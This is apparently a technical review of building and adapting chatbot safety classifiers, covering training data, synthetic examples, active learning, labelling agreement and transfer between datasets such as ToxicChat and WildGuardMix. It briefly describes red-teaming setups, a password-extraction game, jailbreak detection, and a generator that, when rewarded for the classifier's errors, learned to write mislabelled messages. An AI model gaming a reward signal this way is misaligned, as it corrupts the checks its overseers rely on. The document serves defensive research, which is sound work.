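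| RealGuard 8B | about 127,000 | Yes | From WildGuardMix | 0.812 |

Roblox Guard does about as well as the two models trained on ToxicChat, although only 0.5% of its training examples are known to be real messages. RealGuard's lead of 1.2 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.7 points across three seeds. A model can evidently score well with a low percentage of real messages in its training set. Nandwana and colleagues did not train a version of Roblox Guard without real messages, so how much those messages contributed to its score is unknown.

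They trained a version without the generated data, keeping all other settings the same. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 0.748, compared with 0.791 for the full model in their own tests, so the synthetic examples added about four points in a single comparison. To make these examples, a language model read Roblox's safety policy and wrote attacks on it, three other models answered, and further models judged the answers. None of the examples imitate ToxicChat.

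The generated data mattered far more for Roblox's own policy, which includes rules on directing users off the platform and soliciting donations. On a test that the company's experts labelled under that policy, F1 was 0.796 with the generated data and 0.203 without it. Synthetic data can apparently teach a classifier unusual rules that have few examples in public datasets. But the test consists of attacks by Roblox's red-teamers, so it does not measure performance on the company's ordinary traffic.

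Including ToxicChat in a mixture doesn't guarantee a high score either. CoLaGuard 8B was also trained on ToxicChat, but scores 0.733 on the same test messages. These models differ in training method as well as data, so we can't infer the best proportion of real messages from the differences in their scores.

### Synthetic imitations of real messages

A developer can also generate synthetic messages from a small set of real ones. Ilin and colleagues at Apple had language models rewrite and extend prompts from ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and human red-teaming, for example by changing the tense or using synonyms. This produced one million variants, half safe and half unsafe, which the team used to train a language model with 300 million parameters and a classification head.

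| Synthetic variants | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.442 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.644 |
| 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.656 |
| 1 million | 0.554 | 0.565 |

All of the improvement, which was large, came from the first 100,000 of the million variants. AUPRC also rose, so a change of threshold cannot explain the gain. But the classifier started out unusually weak. A plain DeBERTa encoder of about the same size scored 0.745 after training only on ToxicChat's 5,082 messages.

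Selecting the variants that most resembled real messages worked much better than adding more variants. Ilin and colleagues represented each text as a list of numbers and compared the variants with real ToxicChat messages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They discarded variants that scored below 0.60. Training on the rest gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPRC of 0.79, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the million unfiltered variants.

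The filter used real messages from a validation set, but ToxicChat has only a training half and a test half. If the validation messages came from the test half, the filter selected training data that resembled the test data, and the 0.77 score is inflated. Even if the score is accurate, it is no better than what encoders of similar size achieve with ToxicChat's original messages. The imitations may make a small real dataset more useful for training a weak model, but they have not been shown to replace one.

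Making the synthetic messages harder had mixed results. Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on examples that were hard for a small classifier, after discarding the hardest fifth as probable errors. Training on 10,000 of the generator's messages raised AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.737 to 0.783 but lowered F1 from 0.686 to 0.572. The classifier ranked messages better, but its default threshold worked less well, and an operator would need labelled real messages to choose a new one.

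The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator whenever the classifier made mistakes. The generator learned to write unsafe messages when asked for safe ones, and vice versa, so the classifier's apparent mistakes were often correct answers to wrongly labelled messages. After two rounds of this training, F1 fell to 0.470 and AUPRC to 0.694, both below their values before the team added any of the difficult messages.

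## Which messages should be labelled, and by whom?

The number of labels an operator needs depends heavily on how it chooses the messages. In ToxicChat, 1,000 randomly chosen messages contain about 71 toxic ones, while 1,000 chosen after automatic filtering contain about 180. In 2022, OpenAI used a method called active learning to make unsafe messages about 12 times as common among those its annotators read. Both methods can miss harm that the existing classifier doesn't recognise. They also send annotators more borderline messages, on which people often disagree.

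### ToxicChat's filter

Lin and colleagues used Perspective API to avoid reading most of the harmless messages. They labelled a trial batch of 720 messages, compared the labels with Perspective's scores, and chose a cutoff of about 0.04, below which almost no messages were toxic. In the first stage of the project, 4,668 of 7,599 messages scored below the cutoff. The team marked these as harmless without reading them and labelled the other 2,931.

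Perspective is a poor classifier for these messages, catching only 2.7% of the toxic ones at its recommended threshold of 0.7. It still works as a filter because most of the toxic messages score higher than the most innocuous ones. In the trial batch, the filter missed an estimated 1 in 48 toxic messages. If 7.1% of the 7,599 messages were toxic, or about 540, then roughly 529 of them were among the 2,931 that people read, making 18% of those messages toxic. A fifth of ToxicChat's training half contains 77 toxic messages. To find that many, an operator would need about 430 messages selected by the filter, compared with about 1,000 chosen at random.

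ToxicChat needed human labels for only some of its messages. The ToxicChat team later labelled another 2,756 messages by hand, and the released dataset has 5,634 human-labelled messages. Since 2,853 of these are in the test half, people labelled only about 2,800 of the 5,082 training messages.

However, a classifier trained on the data learns to treat the filter's misses as harmless. At a miss rate of 1 in 48, about 11 of the 540 toxic messages would have the wrong label. But 48 is a small sample, and the true rate could be as high as 11%, or about 60 messages. The 1-in-48 estimate is also probably too low, because the team chose the cutoff using the same trial batch.

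A filter trained on online comments is probably more likely to miss polite toxic requests than openly abusive ones. One toxic message in ToxicChat, for example, politely asks for an IQ ranking of races and ends with "Thanks!"

Perspective's filtering also affects test scores. The original ToxicChat scores leave out any false alarms among the messages that Perspective set aside. When the whole test half is scored, a classifier that correctly flags a toxic message the filter missed is charged with a false alarm. Checking for missed messages takes a lot of labelling, because a random sample of 500 set-aside messages would contain only about one toxic message.

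### Active learning

Active learning uses the classifier itself to choose messages, and repeats the choice as the classifier improves. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this for its moderation service:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal details, and score every message with the current classifier.
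2. Select some messages at random, some with high scores for a type of harm, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label the selected messages.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset and repeat.

High-scoring messages supply unsafe examples, and uncertain ones help the classifier separate safe from unsafe messages more precisely. Randomly chosen messages can reveal harm that the classifier scores as safe with high confidence. An operator also needs a random sample to estimate prevalence and set the threshold, because unsafe messages are heavily overrepresented in the other two groups.

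Markov and colleagues compared this method with purely random selection. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 messages from 500,000. The table shows the share of chosen messages that annotators labelled unsafe.

| Type of content | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
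| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |

A batch of 2,000 actively selected messages would contain about 37 on self-harm. Annotators would have to read about 41,000 randomly selected messages to find as many.

Active learning also improved AUPRC more than random selection did in all eight categories. The team measured this on about 5,500 production messages. If these messages were a random sample, only about five of them concerned self-harm, which would make the results for rare categories very noisy.

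In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 159,000 public and synthetic examples, then added 60,000 labelled production messages. On production traffic, AUPRC rose from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm. This is strong evidence from outside ToxicChat that in-domain labels help, although 60,000 is far more than most operators could label.

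*Gandalf the Red* (2025) uses the same loop with fewer labels to sort prompts from a game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. For each type of attack, it trained a simple classifier and repeatedly labelled the prompt closest to the decision boundary, for a total of only 100 to 200 prompts per type. The later picks were often edge cases, such as a prompt that mixed English and Arabic when the category was non-English text.

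In computer security, *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) tested a malicious-command detector that Google retrained daily on labels from its investigations. Over a year of logs, the detector found all 43 attacks caught by a model that was not retrained, plus 10 more, with 77 fewer false alarms.

### Finding harm the classifier does not recognise

Selecting only the messages a classifier is uncertain about can miss new kinds of harm, because the classifier can be confidently wrong about them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which the Chinese security company Sangfor has used to update its guard model since April 2026. The system represents each conversation as a list of numbers and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It groups the conversations with the largest distances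 and sends a group to Sangfor's security team once it contains at least 30 conversations.

The team decides whether the group represents a new harm. If so, language models write and label about 4,000 training examples based on it. Staff spend about two hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours when they labelled data by hand. On a test built from production traffic, F1 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty rose from 0.216 to 0.990.

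But looking for unusual messages can miss new threats. The guard model in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also learns from messages unlike its training data, and it adapted to most new jailbreaks within 38 training updates. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, though, its detector never flagged two types of misinformation because the messages looked like ordinary traffic.

### Are difficult examples worth more?

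Choosing difficult examples helped only slightly when Sreedhar and colleagues tried it on WildGuardMix, which already had labels. They ran a trained guard model four times on each example, with some randomness in its output, and it gave the correct verdict all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated examples with two or three correct verdicts as difficult, added extra copies of these to the training set, and fine-tuned the model again.

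Sreedhar and colleagues report a gain of 0.5%, and their table shows average F1 rising from 0.841 to 0.848. The second round of training may explain part of the gain. When they used reinforcement learning on the difficult examples instead, average F1 fell by 1.1%.

Active learning probably helped OpenAI more because unsafe messages were rare in its traffic. WildGuardMix already contains many unsafe examples, so selecting from it could make the training data harder, but there was no shortage of unsafe examples to correct.

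Training only on hard examples can reduce accuracy. Ming and colleagues tested this with synthetic data for two of Sangfor's new threats. They counted an example as hard if the current model got it wrong at least once in eight attempts or answered with low confidence.

| Training examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play jailbreaks: number | Role-play jailbreaks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
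| All | 4,000 | 0.973 | 4,000 | 0.985 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 0.901 | 1,674 | 0.894 |
| Hard and some easy | 2,740 | 0.986 | 2,235 | 0.984 |

The current model missed most gambling requests but flagged two-thirds of harmless role-play, so most of the hard gambling examples were unsafe and most of the hard role-play examples were safe. Training the new model on these alone skewed its predictions for each threat, and adding a few hundred easy examples corrected this. On a real service, easy harmless messages take almost no work to label, because a filter like ToxicChat's can pick out thousands of them.

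### Human and machine labels

People often disagree about what counts as unsafe, and simple percentages can hide this when most messages are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. ToxicChat's annotators agreed on 96.11% of the trial messages, but they would agree on about 87% by chance alone. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of annotators, their kappa was about 0.71.

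The same calculation, applied to the error rates in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, gives GPT-4o 96.7% agreement with ToxicChat's final labels and a kappa of about 0.74. The annotators initially agreed with each other about as well.

The table compares these values with results from other work. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people judge prompts chosen for their difficulty. *MME-Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on curated items that combine text and images, and *IndicSafe* (2026) did the same on a safety benchmark for South Asia. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compared experts and crowdworkers who judged ads for Google.

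| Labels compared | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | ToxicChat trial messages | about 0.71 |
| GPT-4o with final labels | ToxicChat | about 0.74 |
| Annotators with each other | Difficult prompts | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with annotators | Harm severity of text-and-image items | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with annotators | South Asian benchmark, by category | 0.56 to 0.71 |
| Experts with each other | Borderline ads, easier and harder task | 0.81 and 0.78 |
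| Crowdworkers with experts | The same ads | 0.59 and 0.41 |

People and machine labellers agree less often on difficult messages, which active learning tends to select. The human labels in *Paved with True Intents* matched WildGuardMix's original labels on only 72% of prompts, whereas people who checked a sample of GPT-4's labels for the WildGuard team agreed with 92% of them. A machine labeller that does well on a random sample may therefore do much worse on the messages an operator most needs labelled.

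Krause and Chang tested whether a few expert labels could replace many cheaper ones. A language model labelled ads according to a written policy. Their system then found pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sent them to experts. A model with 3.25 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 250 to 450 of these ads, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.56 on the easier task and 0.38 on the harder one. Training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels gave kappas of 0.36 and 0.23.

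A model with 1.8 billion parameters gained almost nothing from the expert labels. Krause and Chang changed both which ads were labelled and who labelled them, so the benefit of each change is unclear. They tested on borderline ads chosen in the same way as the training ads, which may have favoured the new method.

A language model can label 1,000 messages in minutes, while two people who each spend 30 seconds on every message need about 17 hours between them. But a classifier trained on machine labels can learn the labeller's mistakes. GPT-4o missed 28% of ToxicChat's toxic messages, and adding more of its labels would repeat that error.

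The choice of model also matters. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), six language models labelled 1,000 social media posts about US elections. Their labels agreed less on hate speech (average kappa 0.62) than on conspiracy theories (0.75). To choose between models, *Lost in Localization* (2025) compared six of them with six human experts on only 50 examples, then used a majority vote of three models to label the rest.

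A classifier can learn from its own labels if new attacks resemble old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of human labels, then retrained it weekly on its own labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at one false alarm per thousand harmless messages, the same as when it was retrained weekly on new human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. The test was fairly easy, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks used just 76 templates.

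Human labels need checking too. Markov and colleagues found random checks uninformative because nearly all messages are harmless. For each type of harm, they instead rechecked ten messages labelled unsafe and ten that the classifier scored above 0.5. They also split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to find suspicious labels in the other half. If more than 30% of a sample of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the suspicious messages.

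Privacy can limit who labels the messages. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves rather than show crowdworkers user messages that might still contain personal information.

### User reports

User feedback costs almost nothing to collect, but there is little of it. In the public trial described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked 3% to 4% of the chatbot's messages. Their most common complaint about the larger model was that a message was off topic or ignored them, and they made it about roughly 1% of its messages. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes.

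These ratings covered the overall quality of the chatbot's answers, not just their safety. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily chose thumbs-down for unhelpful answers but were less sure it was the right way to report harmful ones. Some looked for a reporting option in the menus or wanted to tell the chatbot directly.

Some users also misbehave on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), crowdworkers rated 31% of people's messages to BlenderBot 3 as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. An operator that trained directly on users' reports would let such people influence its classifier.

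People who send harmful requests have little reason to report a chatbot that complies, so user reports are more likely to reveal refusals of harmless requests and answers that upset or endanger the user.

Reports from business customers can be more useful. Ming and colleagues say that Sangfor learns of gaps in its coverage of harmful topics mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard model was letting through requests for help with gambling. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automatic detection as a way to find violations. An operator can use such reports to choose messages for trained annotators to label.

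## Does a classifier adapted to one deployment work at another?

A classifier trained on one source of messages usually works on another, but less well than a classifier trained on that second source. After training on ToxicChat, LR-Guard has an F1 of 0.794 on Aegis 2.0 and 0.738 on WildGuardMix. Versions trained on those two datasets score 9 and 15 points higher, respectively, on their own tests. These results compare datasets rather than live chatbots, so they only roughly indicate what an operator would lose by reusing one service's classifier at another.

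The table compares four models, each trained separately on three datasets. The LR-Guard and ARBITER scores come from Islam and colleagues, and the rest come from Islam and Surdeanu.

| Model | Test | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other curated dataset | Trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | Aegis 2.0 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.794 |
| ARBITER | Aegis 2.0 | 0.872 | 0.819 | 0.789 |
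| LEG-large | Aegis 2.0 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.780 |
| Plain DeBERTa-large | Aegis 2.0 | 0.874 | 0.815 | 0.758 |
| LR-Guard | WildGuardMix | 0.889 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| ARBITER | WildGuardMix | 0.891 | 0.842 | 0.734 |
| LEG-large | WildGuardMix | 0.877 | 0.790 | 0.675 |
| Plain DeBERTa-large | WildGuardMix | 0.871 | 0.767 | 0.663 |

In every row, the model trained on the same dataset scores highest and the one trained on ToxicChat scores lowest. Some of ToxicChat's disadvantage may be due to its size. Its training half has fewer than 400 toxic messages, while the two curated sets have many thousands of unsafe prompts.

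### What a direct test would look like

Suppose an operator has a classifier for chatbot A and wants to use it at chatbot B. A direct test would train the classifier on labelled traffic from A and test it on traffic from B, with the same annotators applying one labelling policy to both. It would also need two other scores on B's messages, one for the same classifier before this training and one after training on an equal number of messages from B. The three scores give a simple measure:

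share of the gain that transfers = (S(A) − S(0)) / (S(B) − S(0))

S(0) is the score before training, S(A) the score after training on A's messages, and S(B) the score after training on B's. If the three scores are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80, 60% of the gain transfers. If training on A's messages instead lowers the score to 0.66, the share that transfers is −40%.

The comparisons in the table do not meet these conditions. Two of the three datasets are curated and each has its own policy, so a lower score can come from new messages, a new policy or both. Lin and colleagues came closer when they trained on ConvAbuse, which contains messages to older chatbots, and tested on messages to Vicuna. F1 was about 20 points lower than when they trained on ToxicChat, but the policies differed there too.

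LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat would suit a direct test because they are public and come from different services, but they have only automatic labels. ToxicChat needed about 5,600 human labels, so labelling conversations from two services in the same way would take about 11,000.

### Which errors increase

F1 scores can make a classifier look more transferable than it is when the tests contain different proportions of unsafe messages. Error rates avoid this problem because they are calculated separately for safe and unsafe messages. The next table gives the error rates that Islam and colleagues report for ARBITER, from one training run on each dataset. Each cell shows the percentage of safe messages flagged, then the percentage of unsafe messages missed.

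| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 13.5 / 14.0 | 12.3 / 15.5 | 3.0 / 22.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5 / 7.8 | 6.2 / 13.7 | 5.2 / 12.2 |
| ToxicChat | 12.6 / 26.1 | 6.7 / 36.3 | 2.3 / 9.7 |

In this run, the version trained on ToxicChat missed nearly three times as large a share of the unsafe messages on Aegis 2.0 as on ToxicChat, and flagged over five times as large a share of the harmless ones. Its F1 was still 0.801 on Aegis 2.0, compared with 0.822 on ToxicChat, because more than half of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts are unsafe. If only 7.1% of them were unsafe, as in ToxicChat, its error rates on Aegis 2.0 would give an F1 of about 0.44.

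The share of unsafe prompts can change which of two classifiers scores higher. On Aegis 2.0, the version trained on WildGuardMix has a slightly higher F1 than the one trained on ToxicChat (0.819 against 0.801), although it flags 38.5% of harmless prompts. If only 7.1% of the prompts were unsafe, its F1 would be about 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the ToxicChat version. An operator choosing a classifier for a service with mostly harmless traffic should therefore recalculate published scores using that service's share of unsafe prompts.

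The error rates also show where a new threshold could help. On the WildGuardMix test, the version trained on ToxicChat flags slightly more harmless prompts than the version trained on WildGuardMix and misses 36.3% of unsafe ones, compared with 13.7%. Lowering its threshold would catch more unsafe prompts but also flag more harmless ones, so no threshold can make it match the other version. On the Aegis 2.0 test, the version trained on WildGuardMix has many false alarms but few misses. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unsafe prompts, and might recover much of the loss.

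The classifier transfers better from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat than the reverse. On ToxicChat, the version trained on WildGuardMix is only 2.7 points behind the in-domain version in balanced accuracy. The version trained on ToxicChat is 11.6 points behind on WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix is much larger, covers more kinds of harm and includes 1,888 real messages, any of which could explain the difference. Between ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, the loss is about six points in each direction.

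### New messages or new rules?

Changes in style can lower accuracy even when the rules stay the same. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that putting every Aegis 2.0 test prompt in capital letters lowered balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points across eight types of trained classifier, although the requests, labels and prevalence did not change. The best one dropped from 84.6% to 75.3%. This shows that small classifiers can depend heavily on how a message looks, but few people write only in capitals, so the size of this loss does not predict the loss from moving a classifier between two ordinary services.

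Differences in wording may also explain part of the results for ARBITER and LR-Guard. Islam and Surdeanu compared each test prompt with every training prompt from the other datasets. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "the". Of the WildGuardMix test prompts, 55% had a similarity below 0.1 to every ToxicChat training message, and 43% had a similarity below 0.1 to every Aegis 2.0 training prompt. The classifier trained on ToxicChat, the less similar set, also performed worse. However, a larger training set is more likely to contain a close match, so this pattern may partly reflect the sizes of the training sets.

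About 10% of Aegis 2.0's test prompts closely match a training prompt in WildGuardMix (similarity of at least 0.9), compared with only 0.2% for ToxicChat. WildGuardMix is therefore not fully out-of-domain for that test, and the overlap may partly explain its lead over ToxicChat there.

Differences in which topics count as harmful are another possible cause. Harms in WildGuardMix include copyright violations, disclosure of private information and disinformation, while ToxicChat's annotators worked from definitions of offensive language. The ToxicChat version of ARBITER missed 36.3% of unsafe WildGuardMix prompts, and ToxicChat's annotators would probably have called some of those prompts harmless.

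Islam and Surdeanu tested the effect of missing topics within one dataset by removing examples of four kinds of harm from WildGuardMix's training data and retraining LEG-base. The source and the overall rules stayed the same.

| Removed topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 0.873 | 0.622 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 0.899 | 0.889 |
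| Violence and physical harm | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The classifier recognised three of the four topics about as well when examples of them were left out of its training. It probably learned enough about deception and violence in general from the remaining examples. It did worse on copyright, perhaps because a request for the text of a novel contains nothing alarming and is unsafe only under a specific rule. An operator can therefore expect a classifier's accuracy to transfer better for familiar types of harm than for rules particular to one service.

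Results from companies with unusual policies fit this explanation. General safety datasets rarely cover some of Roblox's and Sangfor's rules, and both companies' guard models did poorly on those rules without training examples generated specifically for them.

Specialist language could cause similar problems. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpGuard* that existing guard models mostly address general conversations and miss some harmful requests that use technical terms. Their own model targets finance, medicine and law. A request to a bank's chatbot for help disguising a transaction might contain no offensive or violent language, so labels from a general chatbot would do little to help the bank's classifier catch it. Conversely, a classifier might wrongly flag a doctor's question about a lethal dose, which can be legitimate on a medical service but alarming elsewhere.

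Even within a single dataset, people apply the rules inconsistently. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that 219 of Aegis 2.0's 1,964 test rows repeat a prompt from the training data, and 34 of those (16%) have a different label there, under the same policy. Some errors in a transfer test will therefore come from inconsistent labels and would remain even if a classifier transferred perfectly.

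### Small trained classifiers and a large prompted model

An operator could use a large general model with a short instruction instead of training a small classifier. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a study from the company Fiddler AI and two universities, compares the two approaches. The researchers trained classifiers with 400 million parameters on 29,095 rows of Aegis 2.0. They gave no safety training to Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a model about 20 times larger, and only instructed it to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

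The team trained an encoder and a decoder in several ways, most of them with 15 random seeds. It removed test prompts that also appeared in the training data, which left 1,709 test prompts. For tests on other sources, it used 10,165 ToxicChat messages, 15,000 prompts from WildJailbreak (a synthetic dataset of direct requests and jailbreaks), and two sets from OR-Bench. One OR-Bench set has 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for a scene about a scientist's hypothetical but ethical experiments. The other has 655 toxic prompts, used to check whether a classifier avoids false alarms only because it flags very little.

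The table's first three score columns give balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. The last two give the percentage of OR-Bench prompts flagged as unsafe.

| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | WildJailbreak | Harmless OR-Bench flagged | Toxic OR-Bench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, all weights | 84.6 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
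| Decoder with head, all weights | 80.8 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder with head, LoRA | 78.0 | 75.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder writing a verdict, all weights | 81.3 | 77.8 | 57.7 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder writing a verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 76.8 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder writing a verdict and a reason, all weights | 82.6 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Decoder writing a verdict and a reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 84.5 | 69.0 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
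| Prompted 8B model | 76.8 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Every trained classifier beat the prompted model on Aegis 2.0, the source of its training data, but scored 8 to 23 points below the prompted model on WildJailbreak. The trained classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless but alarming prompts, while the prompted model flagged 2.6%. The prompted model also caught more of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. On ToxicChat, some trained classifiers did better than the prompted model and others did worse.

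For most operators, the ToxicChat result is the most relevant because ToxicChat is the only one of these outside tests that uses real traffic. WildJailbreak and OR-Bench are synthetic and deliberately difficult, so an ordinary service would see fewer messages like theirs. Their results still matter for a service that attracts jailbreaks or where harmless questions often use violent words.

The comparison is also a limited measure of what training does. The 8B model is larger, belongs to another model family and may have seen the test prompts before its release. The small models performed at chance before training, so they had no safety skills to lose. Of the training examples, 59% were unsafe, partly because the dataset repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts in a second file. The researchers suggest that this may have increased over-flagging.

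### Why a new threshold is not enough

The researchers used ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, to check whether the classifiers only needed different thresholds. The table shows the best and worst of the four classifiers with a classification head. Its OR-Bench row combines the harmless and toxic prompts.

| Test | Prompted 8B model | Encoder, all weights | Decoder with head, LoRA |
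|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.871 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.835 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.560 |
| OR-Bench | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.653 |

On WildJailbreak, the weaker classifier scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores of the two groups overlap so much that no threshold can separate them well.

A classifier with a lower ROC-AUC can still do better at a particular threshold, because ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds. The team therefore set each classifier's threshold to catch the same share of unsafe messages as the prompted model, then compared false alarms. On WildJailbreak, the four trained classifiers flagged 20% to 50% of harmless prompts, against 4.9% for the prompted model. On OR-Bench, they flagged 30% to 87%, against 2.7%. Choosing a threshold for either set would therefore leave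 most of the difference between the trained classifiers and the prompted model.

On ToxicChat, the prompted model gave no readable label for 3.5% of the messages, and which classifier has fewer false alarms at the same recall depends on how those messages are counted. If they count as errors, the best encoder has a false alarm rate of 4.4% and the prompted model 6.9%. If they are left out, the encoder has a rate of 6.4% and the prompted model 3.9%. The second comparison is probably closer to practice, because an operator could ask the model again whenever an answer is unreadable.

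The trained classifiers ranked prompts as well as the larger model on a fifth dataset, a collection of prompts from online forums. But that dataset's labels mark whether a prompt is a jailbreak template, not whether it asks for something harmful, and about a third of its prompts also appear in Aegis 2.0's training data. The result is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers work on new sources.

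### Over-flagging depends on the training data

Training does not always make a classifier react to alarming words. Islam and Surdeanu tested four encoders on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process. The table shows the range across the four. The shares of unsafe prompts caught are calculated from the reported F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

| Training data | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts caught |
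|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 22–40% | about 82–91% |
| ToxicChat | 7–12% | about 59–72% |
| WildGuardMix | 2–6% | about 80–89% |

Training on WildGuardMix gave the fewest false alarms and still caught most of the unsafe prompts. WildGuardMix includes harmless prompts with violent vocabulary, which probably helped. The same data also worked well for the much larger ARBITER, which flagged 4.8% of safe prompts and missed 3% of unsafe ones.

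Training on ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than training on Aegis 2.0, but more misses. Real traffic contains many harmless messages, but relatively few of them look dangerous, as a question about killing a computer process does. An operator whose labelled sample has few such messages could add some from a curated set.

Over-flagging can also vary widely between training runs. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, its standard deviation across seeds was 9 to 20 points on OR-Bench, even though accuracy on Aegis 2.0 usually varied by two points or less. Two runs that score equally well on the operator's own test set can therefore treat harmless messages that sound alarming very differently. Testing several runs on OR-Bench or XSTest before choosing one would reduce the risk of deploying one that over-flags.

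### The cost of adapting a classifier

Replacing the Aegis 2.0 version of LR-Guard with the ToxicChat version raises F1 by 13 points on ToxicChat but lowers it by about nine points on each of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. These figures compare two classifiers trained separately from the same Llama model, so they don't measure forgetting. Measuring that would require training a working guard model further on a service's traffic and then repeating its old tests.

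Further training sometimes improves performance elsewhere. Llama Guard 3 improved on ToxicChat after Wen and colleagues trained it on curated BeaverTails examples, and the Taiwanese guard model TWGuard scored higher on ToxicChat than its base model. But Llama Guard 3 was already weak on ToxicChat before this training, so these cases provide little evidence about the risk to a strong classifier.

A test set drawn from the operator's own traffic may not reveal that a classifier has become worse at detecting a rare type of harm. Suppose 7% of all messages are unsafe, and 1% of those involve a particular harm. A random test set of 5,000 messages would contain only three or four examples of it, so the classifier could lose most of its ability to detect that harm while its overall F1 hardly changed. Operators can guard against this by running a fixed set of older curated tests after every update.

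### Mixing in older data

Training on the new messages together with older data seems to prevent much of the loss. GuardReasoner, LatentGuard (now called RealGuard) and CoLaGuard were all trained on data that included both WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. The table compares their 8-billion-parameter versions with LR-Guard models trained on one dataset, using scores from Islam and colleagues.

| Classifier | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
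|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, mixture | 0.890 | 0.748 |
| LatentGuard, mixture | 0.883 | 0.812 |
| CoLaGuard, mixture | 0.894 | 0.753 |
| LR-Guard, trained on WildGuardMix | 0.889 | 0.693 |
| LR-Guard, trained on ToxicChat | 0.738 | 0.837 |

All three mixtures score within a point of the specialist on WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat they score 3 to 9 points below the specialist, but above the version trained only on WildGuardMix. ToxicChat was at most about 4% of the GuardReasoner data, so giving it more weight might help. The models also differ in training method, and no comparison here changes only the mixture.

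Datasets with conflicting rules can make a mixture worse, as probably happened when Lin and colleagues combined six older toxicity datasets. An operator can reduce this problem by relabelling the older examples under the new policy, or by including the relevant policy in the input with each example so that the classifier can learn that the same request is unsafe under one set of rules and safe under another.

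### Separate adapters and thresholds

Because LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged, an operator can keep one base model and a separate adapter, or set of LoRA weights, for each service. Switching off an adapter restores the base model's original behaviour exactly. LR-Guard's published settings imply that its safety adapter has about 42 million parameters, roughly 0.5% as many as the Llama model it modifies. *ExpGuard* describes the Defensive and Permissive versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard as LoRA adaptations of the same model, Llama Guard.

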